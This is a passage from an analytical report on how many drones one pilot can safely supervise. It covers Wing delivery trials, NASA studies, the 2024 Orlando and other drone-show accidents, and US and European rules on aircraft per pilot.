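Here w is the total monitoring workload, a is the workload of monitoring one drone, n is the number of drones, and r sets how quickly workload grows. The researchers chose 0.5 for r, based on two of Adams's earlier projects. With that value, going from 29 drones to 76 raises monitoring workload by about 18 percent, compared with 162 percent if every drone added the same amount.

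Even with the gentler formula, the model predicted an overall score of 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more, both high enough to mean that pilots would be overloaded in every condition. The sensor scores were about a third as high. Adams and colleagues had expected them to be substantially lower than the predictions, and they attribute the gap to the limits of the modeling tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues have since returned to the modeling problem in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025).

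Another possible explanation is that the sensor scores and the model's scores are on different scales. If so, a sensor score of 29 may be closer to overload than it looks. The comparison between the trials is more reliable because it does not depend on where the threshold is.

### What the pilots failed to notice

To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked the pilot three questions in every ten-minute period: which crewed aircraft in the outer ring of the display was the most erratic, whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether the pilot expected the system's operability to change in the next two minutes.

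Most of these questions were easy to get right. In the routine and weather periods, the researchers accepted any crewed aircraft on the display as the most erratic one. The right answer to the two questions about the future was almost always "no," so a pilot who had stopped paying attention could still have scored well. The exception was the weather period, when "no" counted as correct only if the pilot had already paused deliveries.

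The percentages in the table correspond to 12 wrong answers out of 216, and nine of the 12 came in the weather period. In the first trials, four of the six pilots answered incorrectly when asked roughly two minutes after the weather changed. Three of them were still wrong at the eight-minute mark, more than five minutes after the change. The weather period was the only one that tested whether pilots had noticed something important, and they got seven of the 12 questions about the future wrong in the first trials, compared with two of 12 in the busiest trial.

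Adams and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to learning, since the pilots had already seen one weather change. All but the first two pilots were also told when to expect the report. The display probably made changes harder to notice. Wing's usual weather tools show live conditions that the researchers could not alter, so they used a slide of coded text instead. In one version, the only sign of high wind was that "16012KT" became "17022KT," meaning the wind had risen from 12 to 22 knots. Pilots in NASA's Reaper experiment similarly handled alarms well but did much less well with things they had to remember to check.

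The missed weather changes are more serious than they appear from the overall percentages, because a Wing pilot's main job is to pause deliveries. Until the pilot notices the wind, the software can keep sending out drones.

### Does the number of aircraft matter?

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk" the traditional theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. For several reasons, the experiment may not support such a broad conclusion.

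Every pilot flew the busiest trial second. Many said their workload felt higher at the start, especially in their first trial, because they did not know what to expect. They also consulted the manual and asked questions far more often in the first trials (289 times, compared with 38 in the busiest trial). Practice would have made the second trial easier, which could hide extra work caused by the additional drones. Having half the pilots start with the busiest trial would have helped to separate the two effects.

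The researchers also did not test perception, the first level of situation awareness. They asked pilots what they understood and expected, but not whether they had seen, for example, that a particular drone was off course. They left out the land-now command to reduce variation between pilots. None of the unexpected events was a fault in a single drone that required the pilot's help, so the trials cannot show how a pilot with 90 aircraft would find the one in trouble and decide what to do.

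Six pilots is also a small sample. The researchers calculated that it gave them an 89 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Wing has a commercial interest in the result, and it supplied the pilots, the simulator and some of the staff who ran the trials. One stated aim is to inform regulators about how far such operations can safely grow.

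A better explanation for the flat workload scores, suggested by the eye-tracking data, is that extra drones add very little work when they need nothing from the pilot. In the busiest trial, the average pilot spent about 32 minutes looking at crewed traffic and less than 10 minutes looking at Wing's drones. When there were fewer than half as many drones, pilots looked at them for more than 11 minutes. Pilots were watching one stretch of airspace, and the amount of crewed traffic in it did not depend on how many deliveries Wing was making.

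This result is compatible with fan-out, which rises as each vehicle needs less of the operator's time. The experiment is good evidence that workload need not increase with every added aircraft, but only in a system where the software works and the pilot does not have to deal with individual drones.

Adams has since put more emphasis on what the pilot has to do. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) covers a talk she gave to specialists from government, industry and universities. She said the pilot's role, the complexity of the surroundings, the size of the area and the need to communicate all affect these operations. She argued that communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, drive changes in workload and performance.

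Adams and colleagues always intended the Wing trials as a baseline, and expected the number of drones and launch sites to have little or no effect. They planned a second phase to vary factors they thought would matter more, such as the size of the area, the density of drones and the variety of terrain. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published results from it.

### Four firefighting aircraft

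A later study led by Adams shows that the job is different when the pilot has to talk. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, in which one certified pilot supervised four large drones that dropped water or fire retardant. The drones followed planned routes, but the pilot still had to give each one simple commands, such as to take off.

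The drone pilot had to quickly acknowledge each radio instruction from an "air boss," who coordinated the drones fighting the fire. The nearby airport had no control tower, so the drone pilot also listened to the pilots of crewed aircraft talking to each other and steered the drones clear of them. If an instruction came while the drone pilot was changing a drone's route to avoid a collision, the pilot could hear the air boss's voice without understanding the command.

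The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft. It fell most when two aircraft entered the airspace at the same time from places far apart. Distance also caused difficulty in the Wing trials. In the busiest trial, the two crewed aircraft appeared far apart on the display, and pilots could not gather information about both at once as they had in the earlier trials. Adams and colleagues think this separation, not the number of drones, explains why pilots' eyes moved around more.

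The two studies fit Adams's argument that tasks matter more than the number of aircraft, since pilots supervising four firefighting drones had trouble that pilots supervising 76 delivery drones did not. But the studies do not isolate communication as the cause, because the firefighting pilots also had to command each aircraft and steer it away from traffic. The number of aircraft also matters if each drone receives its own radio instructions, because adding drones then adds radio calls.

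Tests of larger aircraft that must deal with air traffic control involve far fewer aircraft per operator. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports a simulation in the San Francisco Bay Area in which one supervisor looked after three autonomous aircraft and coordinated with controllers. The researchers measured the supervisor's awareness, workload and speed in answering radio calls.

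### When several deliveries need new routes

NASA has also studied delivery work in which the pilot must handle individual drones. Beginning in 2020, it worked with Uber on designs for food delivery in San Diego, in which one operator supervised nine drones. In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, ten experts with flying experience went through four imagined situations on slides. In one, a drone's battery failed and a backup took over. In another, the authorities suddenly closed some airspace, which affected four drones within minutes. The hardest situation combined these two, so five of the nine drones had a problem.

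The experts could consider each slide at their own pace, so the exercise tested the design of the displays and procedures, not reaction speed. Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that a cue before a task switch may reduce the delays and mistakes that switching causes.

Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) simulated airspace closures in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*. They varied how many drones each closure affected and whether the pilot planned the new routes by hand or with automated help. With automated help, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported much lower workload. Pilots almost always kept the drones out of the closed area with either method. High ground made the job harder because pilots often had to send a drone several route changes instead of one.

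Because of the pandemic, the pilots gave spoken instructions to a researcher who worked the controls. The response times therefore include time spent talking and listening, and are a poor guide to how long a pilot with direct control would take. The comparison between manual and automated planning should still hold, since both used the same procedure.

When a closure affects four drones, NASA's pilot may have to change up to four routes. A Wing pilot facing bad weather gives one command to pause new deliveries, whether there are 30 drones or 90. This design makes a very high ratio of drones to pilots possible, but a pause stops every new delivery the pilot is responsible for, even if only a few of the drones would have come near the problem.

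### One problem at a time

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia have studied larger numbers of aircraft with their own ground station software. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023) tested an early version in simulated and real flights and described the tests in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*. Each operator had only one aircraft but did much more for it than a Wing pilot does, including loading the flight plan, launching the drone and landing it.

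Aerospace America reports later work in which the Langley researchers and researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology asked operators about supervising several aircraft. The operators said they would need to leave routine tasks to automation to have time for emergencies, and the researchers concluded that operators could focus on only one issue at a time. When shown static mock-ups of a 10-aircraft display, the operators worried about the amount of information. The researchers thought that going from four aircraft to 10 would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display.

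Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the results, took them as the first practical indication that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more cautious, saying the limit depends on what the operator has to do. His caution seems right, because operators' worries about a crowded mock-up do not show how well they would perform. They were also judging a display that gave details of each aircraft, which a Wing pilot seldom needs.

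The finding about attention is harder to dismiss. The Wing trials do not contradict it, because the pilots usually had only one problem to deal with at a time, however many drones were flying. If two drones had needed a decision at the same moment, one might have had to wait.

### Handing a troubled aircraft to a colleague

One way to shorten that wait is m:N operations, in which m operators share responsibility for N aircraft. Five people might look after 100 drones together, for example, instead of each having a fixed group of 20. Smith and colleagues favor this arrangement because operators can pass aircraft to each other when one of them gets busy, or hand an aircraft to a specialist.

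According to Aptima, Politowicz described how Langley plans to do this in its own flights. If an aircraft becomes "unhealthy," its operator hands it to a colleague, who can concentrate on it while the first operator continues with the healthy ones. The plan takes into account whether the work can be finished quickly and whether it needs sustained attention, since a problem that one command can solve is hardly worth a handover.

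The disadvantage is that the operator who knows most about the faulty aircraft hands it over. The colleague has to find out where it is, what has gone wrong and what the first operator has already tried, all while the aircraft is in trouble. Handing over the healthy aircraft instead would avoid this, but the colleague would then have to take on many aircraft at once. Langley's choice makes most sense when there are many healthy aircraft and the fault leaves enough time for a short briefing.

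A handover must also be secure. At the same meeting Chris Lyman, who leads a US Army team working on autonomy, said the system must verify that the person taking over is allowed to control the aircraft, and must check whether anyone has compromised it.

Handing over aircraft also requires another pilot who is free to take them. The Air Force had the same staffing problem with the second pilot's seat in its prototype Predator station. Handovers help little when a storm or airspace closure affects everyone's aircraft, because no colleague is free.

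### The ratios companies use in 2026

Delivery companies now have permission for one pilot to supervise far more than the three to five aircraft in most NASA experiments. Raju lists three limits for Wing, depending on the country and the rules it flies under. Zipline's *An Operator's Experience* (2026) lists one pilot for 100 aircraft among the approvals that have helped the company grow.

| Company and permission | Aircraft per pilot | Launch sites per pilot |
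|---|---|---|
| Wing, US air carrier rules (Part 135) | 32 | 6 |
| Wing, US small-drone rules (Part 107) | 100 | No limit |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | No limit |
| Zipline, approval listed by the company | 100 | n/a |

The limit that matters most for Wing's ordinary US deliveries should be 32 aircraft and six launch sites, rather than 100 aircraft, at least until new rules known as Part 108 take effect. Part 107 allows exceptions, called waivers, to many of its restrictions. But the text of the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbids a waiver for flying out of the pilot's sight when the drone carries someone else's property for pay.

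That limit is close to the roughly 30 drones in flight during the quieter trials in the Oregon State study, though even those trials had at least 10 launch sites. Under the Part 135 limits, the busiest trial would have needed four pilots instead of one for its 24 sites. So the study went up to many more drones per pilot than Wing can currently use for most paid deliveries in the US.

The permitted ratio is a maximum, and pilots may usually supervise far fewer aircraft. Zipline reports about 3,000 deliveries a day across all its countries. If each flight took half an hour and the company spread the flights evenly over 24 hours, only about 63 drones would be in the air worldwide at once. Demand has busy periods, but the calculation suggests that few pilots can be supervising close to 100 aircraft for long.

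Zipline's limit is much lower in other circumstances. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) it received from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, allows up to 10 drones per pilot at two named sites. The waiver requires people on the ground to watch the surrounding airspace, keeps everyone not involved out of the area, and forbids carrying other people's property for pay. The pilot must stop operations as soon as safely possible if an outside aircraft enters the area or the satellite navigation signal fails.

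The waiver also sets requirements that do not depend on the pilot's attention. The ground station must alert the pilot if a drone's performance degrades, if it leaves its permitted area or if its control link fails. A failure in one drone must not interfere with any other. Each drone must also have an independent system for ending the flight safely inside the permitted area if the control system fails.

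## The Orlando drone show accident of 2024

Zipline must keep one drone's failure from affecting the others. This is hard in a light show, where hundreds of drones fly close together on paths timed in advance. On December 21, 2024, drones collided during a show over Lake Eola in downtown Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Thousands of people were watching, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

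Sky Elements, the Texas company running the show, had one remote pilot in command for 500 drones, under an FAA waiver. Each drone weighed about 1 kg and had four propellers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, published preliminary findings, then its conclusions in September 2026.

### From setup to collision

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the setup was standard. The crew laid out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake and checked that all the show computers had the same up-to-date programming. About five drones then failed to accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before the 6:30 p.m. start, all 500 drones were on the network.

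The crew rebooted the whole fleet to get the drones into "show ready" mode. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. The crew armed the remaining 498 drones and started the countdown.

The first visible sign of trouble came at liftoff, when the drones did not rise in even layers. As they lit up and moved to form the show's first picture, they shifted position and altitude, and some collided. Drones fell to the ground and into the lake, and one sped toward the audience. A drone hit the boy in the face and chest, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that he needed open-heart surgery. The city canceled that evening's second show.

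The sky was clear and the wind was only 6 knots, so the weather does not explain the accident. About 48 drones were affected, nearly a tenth of those that took off. Sky Elements recovered 42 of them, law enforcement recovered one, and five probably sank in the lake.

### What the final report changed

The two sets of findings explain the accident differently. The September 2026 conclusions in the table come from WDBO's *NTSB* (2026).

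| | Preliminary report | Conclusions of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight paths | Nobody had sent the drones the file with the final paths, and the show's center was slightly out of place | The center was about 5 m from the intended location, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths |
| Direction of the show | Rotated by 7°, which put the safety fence too close to the audience | The 7° error moved the show about 18 m closer to spectators |
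| Safety fence | Set to 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m | The company had changed its standard from 5 m to 1 m only 12 days earlier, and the pilot had not updated the laptop |
| Differences between drones | Two drones removed after the reboot | A change to the show's center had reached only 498 of the 500 drones |
| Checks by other people | n/a | The company had no formal process for independently verifying critical settings before launch |

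The NTSB's probable cause is the pilot's failure to position the show's center over the actual launch site. Several drones crossed paths during takeoff. If the software matched each drone to the nearest starting point in the plan, a 5-meter error could have given many drones a path meant for a neighbor. The unsent file, which early coverage blamed, may still have contributed, for example if it held paths calculated after the last adjustment.

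The two drones that missed the change to the center may be the same two that the crew removed. If so, they were on the ground when the others took off, and the mismatch cannot have caused a collision.

The rotation mattered because its effect grows with distance from the pivot point. A 7-degree error moves a drone about 12 meters sideways for every 100 meters from that point, so an angle that is easy to overlook on a laptop map can bring the far edge of a show much closer to the crowd.

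The safety fence, or geofence, is a software boundary that limits where drones may fly. Its buffer setting apparently determined how far drones could stray beyond the planned show, so the old 5-meter setting reduced the safety area by putting the fence 4 meters closer to the audience than a 1-meter setting would have. The fence had also rotated with the show, so the same mistake displaced both the drones and the boundary meant to contain them.

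FOX 35 Orlando reported that, after the preliminary findings, Sky Elements called the accident an isolated incident involving actions outside its established procedures. That explanation looks incomplete given the final conclusions. The pilot did enter the wrong position, but the company had no formal check that would have caught the error, and it had changed a safety setting without making sure the new value reached the pilot's laptop.

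### What the green display told the pilot

Green presumably meant that a drone was connected, had restarted properly and had passed its own checks. This information allowed the crew to find two faulty drones among 500 within minutes. But a drone can be working properly and still have the wrong flight path.

The pilot could not tell from the display whether the planned launch grid matched the real one, or whether the show was pointing in the right direction, because a drone that accurately follows the wrong coordinates reports no fault. The crew had also spent the last minutes before the show getting the drones to connect, so an almost entirely green display probably looked like proof that they had solved the problem.

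More warnings about individual drones would not necessarily have helped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated a July 2023 show in Melbourne that lost 427 of its 500 drones in a harbor. Its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, says the show's software displayed a pop-up warning if an upload failed. Such a warning can miss a file that nobody tried to send.

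The Melbourne display hid a different problem, because it marked errors as minor that together meant the wind was too strong for the whole fleet. It showed errors in red if the pilot had to act immediately, orange if the drone would return by itself, and blue if the pilot only had to monitor them. Being out of position was a blue error. That makes sense for one drone that has drifted a meter, but soon after launch 85 drones had errors, and all those with a visible error type were out of position.

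The same screen showed the wind speed in its upper right corner, but neither Melbourne pilot knew this, and the screen gave no alert when the wind exceeded the drones' limit. They could have seen the cause of their trouble if they had known where to look, whereas a pilot in Orlando could not have found the mistake by checking the green lights.

### Why the pilot let the show continue

After the collisions, the Orlando pilot watched the remaining drones directly and through the data they sent back. He told the NTSB that he considered the steps needed to pause the show, how to recover the drones already in the air, and their planned flight paths. He decided that letting the show continue was safest for the audience and the aircraft.

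According to Skybrush's *Adapt show and plan collective RTH*, part of the manual for a drone-show program, most show drones don't communicate with each other and have no means of avoiding collisions, so only the timing and accuracy of their planned paths keep them apart. In Melbourne, the planned distance between drones was as little as 1.5 meters. A command that takes hundreds of drones off their paths can therefore cause the collisions it is meant to prevent.

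Skybrush's *Feature highlights* lists several ways to stop a whole fleet, and each has a different weakness:

| Command | What the drones do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or hold | Stay where they are | Wind can push them out of position, and their batteries keep draining |
| Ordinary return | Fly straight home | Their paths can cross |
| Land | Descend where they are | There may be people or other drones below |
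| Motor cutoff | Fall | Nobody controls the descent |
| Planned group return | Fly home on coordinated routes | The crew must prepare the routes in advance, and the drones must still be on their planned paths |

The Melbourne pilot did try to stop the show. About a minute after the launch command, the fleet automatically began moving toward the show area, although many drones were already out of position. Half a minute later the pilot ordered the drones to hold but had not selected any, so the command failed. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected. By then the wind was more than twice the drones' limit, and most of them descended into the harbor while trying to hold position. According to the ATSB, an ordinary return command would probably have caused many collisions.

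In Orlando the remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. The pilot's decision to continue may still not have been the safest choice, because the drones were flying about 18 meters too close to the audience. He probably did not know this, since Sky Elements found the rotation only when it reviewed the flight logs. A better time to stop would have been at liftoff, when the layers rose unevenly and the drones had not yet moved toward their first picture, though he would have had very little time to understand what he was seeing.

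A planned group return solves part of the problem. Skybrush's *Collective RTH* describes three phases. The ground station first informs all the drones while the show continues. The drones then slow to a stop along their original paths, and then fly home on coordinated routes. Nobody can cancel or suspend the procedure once it has begun, though the pilot can still switch to an ordinary return or landing. Skybrush labels the feature experimental.

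Such a return would probably not have prevented the first collisions in Orlando, because the drones stay on their existing paths while they slow down, and those paths were wrong. It would be more useful for a problem that leaves most of the fleet in formation, such as an approaching storm.

### Angle Lake

A drone show over Angle Lake in SeaTac, Washington, on July 4, 2024, had a better outcome because the failure affected only part of the fleet. The show lost 55 of its 200 drones in the lake, but no injuries were reported. Mathew Quinn, the show's pilot and the head of Great Lakes Drone Co., blamed a loss of GPS. In FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*, he said that every drone had a lock on at least 28 satellites before takeoff and that the affected drones were still receiving commands. A green display before launch would have been correct, but it would not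 have helped the pilot predict the failure minutes later.

According to Quinn's statement on the SeaTac Blog (2024), he tried to stop the show and bring the drones back, but more of them lost GPS and could not locate "home". A drone needs a position fix to return but can descend without one. The 55 drones switched to an emergency landing mode, while the other 145 survived. Quinn chose not to override the landing mode because he feared that drones would fly away or hurt someone.

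In GeekWire's *Drone company CEO looking for answers to loss of devices into lake*, Quinn said the drones made controlled landings. Some reports described them as falling. The lost drones were worth about $143,000 at the reported $2,600 each, and the show cost the city $40,000. Days after the show, Quinn still did not know why the GPS had failed.

The company's waiver already allowed for drones ending up in the lake, so the pilot did not have to work out a safe response during the failure. Sky Elements' contract also required its drones to stay over water. But a drone damaged in a collision may not fall straight down, and the rotated show left less room between the drones and the crowd.

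### Lessons for design

A ground station should confirm which plan each drone has, not just that the drone is ready. It could read back the center, heading, fence and flight paths from every drone, compare them with an approved version, and prevent the fleet from arming if anything differs. The crew would have to repeat this check after any reboot or late change. In Orlando, the check would have detected the unsent file and any drones that had missed an update. It would also have detected the outdated fence setting if the approved version came from the company and not from the pilot's laptop.

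This check would not have caught the misplaced center, because nearly all the drones had the same wrong value. To catch that error, someone has to compare the plan with the actual site. The night before the Melbourne show, the crew flew ten drones 10 meters up, mainly to test for radio interference, and discovered that the programmed launch location was wrong. A similar test in Orlando, with a few drones at the corners of the grid, might have exposed the error before 498 drones took off.

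Sky Elements has since told the NTSB that a chief pilot or second-in-command will verify the setup before each launch, and that crews will have more time to prepare. That person should measure the site separately, because someone who only reads the same laptop may approve the same mistake. The fence also needs its own reference point, such as the measured edge of the crowd, so that rotating the show does not rotate the fence.

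Crews also need a way to land only the drones that have lost their position, while the others continue or return together, and they need to rehearse it. Practice would show whether a crew can select the right drones in time, which the Melbourne pilot failed to do on the first attempt.

The easiest place to add a stop is just after takeoff. The Melbourne company now has several go/no-go points during the launch sequence. Designers could go further and have the drones hover above the launch site until the pilot confirms they are in the right positions. If the pilot is unsure or too busy to respond, the drones stay away from the audience instead of automatically starting the show.

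## Civil aviation rules on aircraft per pilot

Sky Elements could put one pilot in charge of 500 drones only because the FAA had waived the usual US limit of one drone per pilot. Section 107.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, sets that limit for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) that fly under Part 107. Nobody may handle the controls, serve as remote pilot in command or act as visual observer (a person who helps the pilot by watching the drone) for more than one drone at a time.

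The one-aircraft limit also covers the pilot in command, who remains responsible even when someone else handles the controls. Otherwise, a company could put one qualified pilot in charge of ten assistants, each flying a drone. Using automation also does not allow a person to operate more than one small drone at once, according to FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law, a firm that helps drone businesses get approvals.

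### What a waiver applicant has to show

The FAA can waive the limit if the applicant shows that the flights will be safe under the waiver's conditions. The law firm reproduces the agency's example application as *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*. The imaginary applicant wants to fly four eight-rotor drones at once. It identifies each aircraft, the rule it wants waived and the dates, and must explain why the operation is safe. Rupprecht warns that the sample covers only the hazards of that scenario. The firm has obtained waivers for light shows and for groups of crop-spraying drones, which present quite different hazards.

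Zipline's waiver for 10 drones per pilot gives a better idea of what the FAA wants in practice. The waiver requires safeguards against equipment failures and also simplifies the pilot's decisions. If an outside aircraft enters the area, the pilot must stop the whole operation, so the pilot doesn't have to work out which of the 10 drones is in its way.

These conditions would not necessarily have prevented the Orlando accident, in which the drones worked properly but followed a plan set in the wrong place. An applicant may prove that it can handle equipment failures and still miss its own setup mistakes.

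Companies have to get around other rules besides Section 107.35. Larger drones and most paid deliveries fly under other parts of the regulations, with their own approvals, which is how Wing got one limit of 32 aircraft per pilot and another of 100. AUVSI, a drone industry trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this "patchwork" of waivers and exemptions has made it hard for companies to expand. BVLOS, or "beyond visual line of sight," means that the operator cannot see the drone.

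### Part 108: a company in place of a pilot

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a single set of rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. The notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA, 2025), covers deliveries, farming, surveying and several other uses. Aircraft could generally fly no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 87 knots, and weigh no more than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including cargo, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA would also stop granting Part 107 waivers for these flights, according to DroneXL (2025).

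The biggest change for the question of aircraft per pilot is that Part 108 has no pilots.

| | Part 107 | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The remote pilot in command | The company, with an operations supervisor in charge |
| Who watches the aircraft | The pilot | A flight coordinator |
| Who checks that person's qualifications | The FAA, through a knowledge test | The company |
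| Controls | Often a hand controller with joysticks | Buttons, knobs or a touchscreen for simple commands |
| Aircraft per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | As many as the coordinator can safely manage |

The operations supervisor makes sure that the company follows the rules and trains its staff. DroneXL quotes the FAA's explanation of the proposal, which describes the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safety of all the company's drones. The guidance for Part 107 uses almost the same words for the pilot of a single aircraft. Under Part 108, the person with final authority might therefore be responsible for a hundred drones without watching any of them.

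The flight coordinator watches the aircraft. Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the role to a traditional pilot in command, but without the formal certification. A coordinator would need at least five hours of recent experience with the same make and model, supervised by someone qualified, but no medical certificate. Staff could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Those limits may prevent exhaustion, but they don't address the decline in vigilance that can begin after half an hour of monitoring.

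The sources disagree about whether every operation would need a coordinator. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists both positions as requirements for companies with the higher of two levels of approval. According to DroneXL, a coordinator is necessary only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If the manufacturer persuaded the FAA that its drone needed no coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it, and a limit on aircraft per person would not apply.

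### What the coordinator could still do

Coordinators would have to be able to intervene, but only through simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. The proposal excludes designs that depend on a stick, yoke, throttle, rudder pedals or a hand controller with joysticks.

This is still more control over a single drone than Wing's pilots have, since they can essentially only pause deliveries or order aircraft to land. A coordinator who saw a drone drifting toward a crane could tell it to climb, but with 100 aircraft would first have to notice the right one and select it.

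The restriction also means that engineers can't rely on a person to steer when automation fails. In the *FleetScape* simulation, pilots took manual control after navigation failures and collision warnings. If that meant steering by joystick, Part 108 would not allow it. The drone would have to handle the failure on its own or with a few simple commands from the coordinator. This should reduce the coordinator's workload, but only if the software can handle the failures that pilots used to handle.

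### Does the proposal limit the number of aircraft?

The proposal limits how many active aircraft an operator could have under a permit, the simpler level of approval. DLA Piper lists the maximum as 100 for deliveries, 50 for demonstrations, 25 for surveying, and 10 for farming. A recreational flyer could have one aircraft. A company that wants more than 100 delivery drones would need a certificate instead, which requires a formal safety management system, FAA-accepted training, and validation tests.

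These limits apply to the whole fleet, not to the number of aircraft each person supervises. A delivery company with 100 drones would be within the limit whether it had ten coordinators or one. Nobody working under a delivery permit could supervise more than 100 drones, but a certificate could remove even that limit.

There are three different accounts of who would set the number for each coordinator:

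- Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, cites section 108.210(b), under which a company may not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal conditions and emergencies. She adds that FAA-approved standards would determine what is safe.
- DroneXL reports that the manufacturer would decide whether a coordinator may supervise more than one of its aircraft.
- The FAA's fact sheet promises that the agency will evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case.

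They probably describe successive steps, in which the manufacturer would establish what its aircraft and control station allow, the company would propose how to staff its operation, and the FAA would review the result. The manufacturer can't know how busy the airspace will be over a particular town, and the company may not know how the software behaves in rare failures, so each has information the other needs. The weak point is the standard for "safely managed," because without a common test, two companies could defend very different numbers of aircraft per pilot for the same drone.

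Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* points out that the FAA repeatedly promises "scalable" operations without defining the term. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, from the same publisher, reports that some experts find the FAA's proposed rule inconsistent about when one supervisor may oversee a fleet.

### The dispute over certificates

A coalition of aviation groups that includes AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and private pilots, wants the FAA to certify key personnel instead of leaving their qualifications to the company. The FAA responds that certification does not suit the flying it expects under Part 108. Part 107 focuses on the pilot's knowledge because many small drones depend on hand flying. Part 108 would shift most of the pilot's functions to technology, so the FAA proposes to regulate the aircraft and the company more closely and the individual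 less.

The FAA is right that today's certificate would prove little about a coordinator's ability. The Part 107 test is a knowledge test on airspace rules with no practical component, so passing it does not show whether someone can find the one drone in trouble among 80. But this supports requiring a different test at least as much as it supports requiring none. Under the proposal, the company would decide whether a coordinator was ready, even though it saves money with every aircraft it adds to that coordinator's share.

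### Crewed aircraft that nobody sees

The most prominent objection concerns right of way. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would, in some circumstances, have to yield to drones. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Drones would yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position with ADS-B, the standard system.

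High ratios of drones to coordinators depend on other aircraft broadcasting their positions. A coordinator with dozens of drones can't watch for traffic around each one, so software has to avoid collisions, and the simplest way for it to find other aircraft is to receive their broadcasts. The software and the coordinator may both miss an aircraft that doesn't broadcast.

The crewed aircraft's pilot may not see the drone either. Drones would broadcast an identification signal, but DroneXL notes that crewed aircraft have no means of receiving it. It also reports that most police and government aircraft do not broadcast ADS-B, even when they fly below 500 feet, close to the altitudes where the drones would be. Helicopter pilots could therefore have to give way to a small drone that they can detect only by eye. AOPA wants the FAA to keep the existing rules, which are based on how easily each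 kind of aircraft can maneuver, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. That would be safer for aircraft that do not broadcast, but it would make the drones more expensive or limit where they can fly.

The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on July 10, but the FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule was still under review on the morning of December 8, so the ratio provisions could still change, and companies have to keep using their waivers and exemptions.

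### Europe and Britain

European regulators start from the risk of the whole operation rather than a limit of one aircraft per pilot. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories, in order of increasing risk. A delivery company that flies drones beyond the pilot's sight normally falls into the specific category and has to apply to a national aviation authority with a risk assessment. Britain kept this framework when it left the European Union, and its Civil Aviation Authority now uses its own version of the usual risk assessment method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

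An applicant using SORA first estimates the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The applicant then estimates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two estimates determine a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence that the operation meets a list of safety objectives.

The number of drones per pilot is not one of SORA's main inputs. SORA addresses it mostly through other objectives, such as procedures, training and an evaluation of whether the displays and controls suit the mission. For a low-risk operation, the applicant may be able to rely on inspection or analysis for that evaluation, while riskier operations call for demonstrations or simulations. This sensibly requires better evidence where a mistake would do more harm. But an operation that poses little danger to people on the ground can still be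 difficult for the pilot. Flying 50 drones over empty farmland may count as low-risk under SORA, yet a single pilot may be unable to cope when several of them fail.

In practice, a company in either the US or Europe needs an individual approval to have one pilot operate several drones, and that approval can specify a maximum. The US starts with a limit of one aircraft per pilot and grants exceptions, while European authorities start with a risk assessment. Part 108 would bring the US closer to Europe by dropping the general limit of one.

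### A fixed ratio or a performance test

A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to count people and aircraft. It also prevents a company from gradually giving each operator more drones when staff are short. And it limits how often two drones need help at the same time, a frequency that rises much faster than the number of drones.

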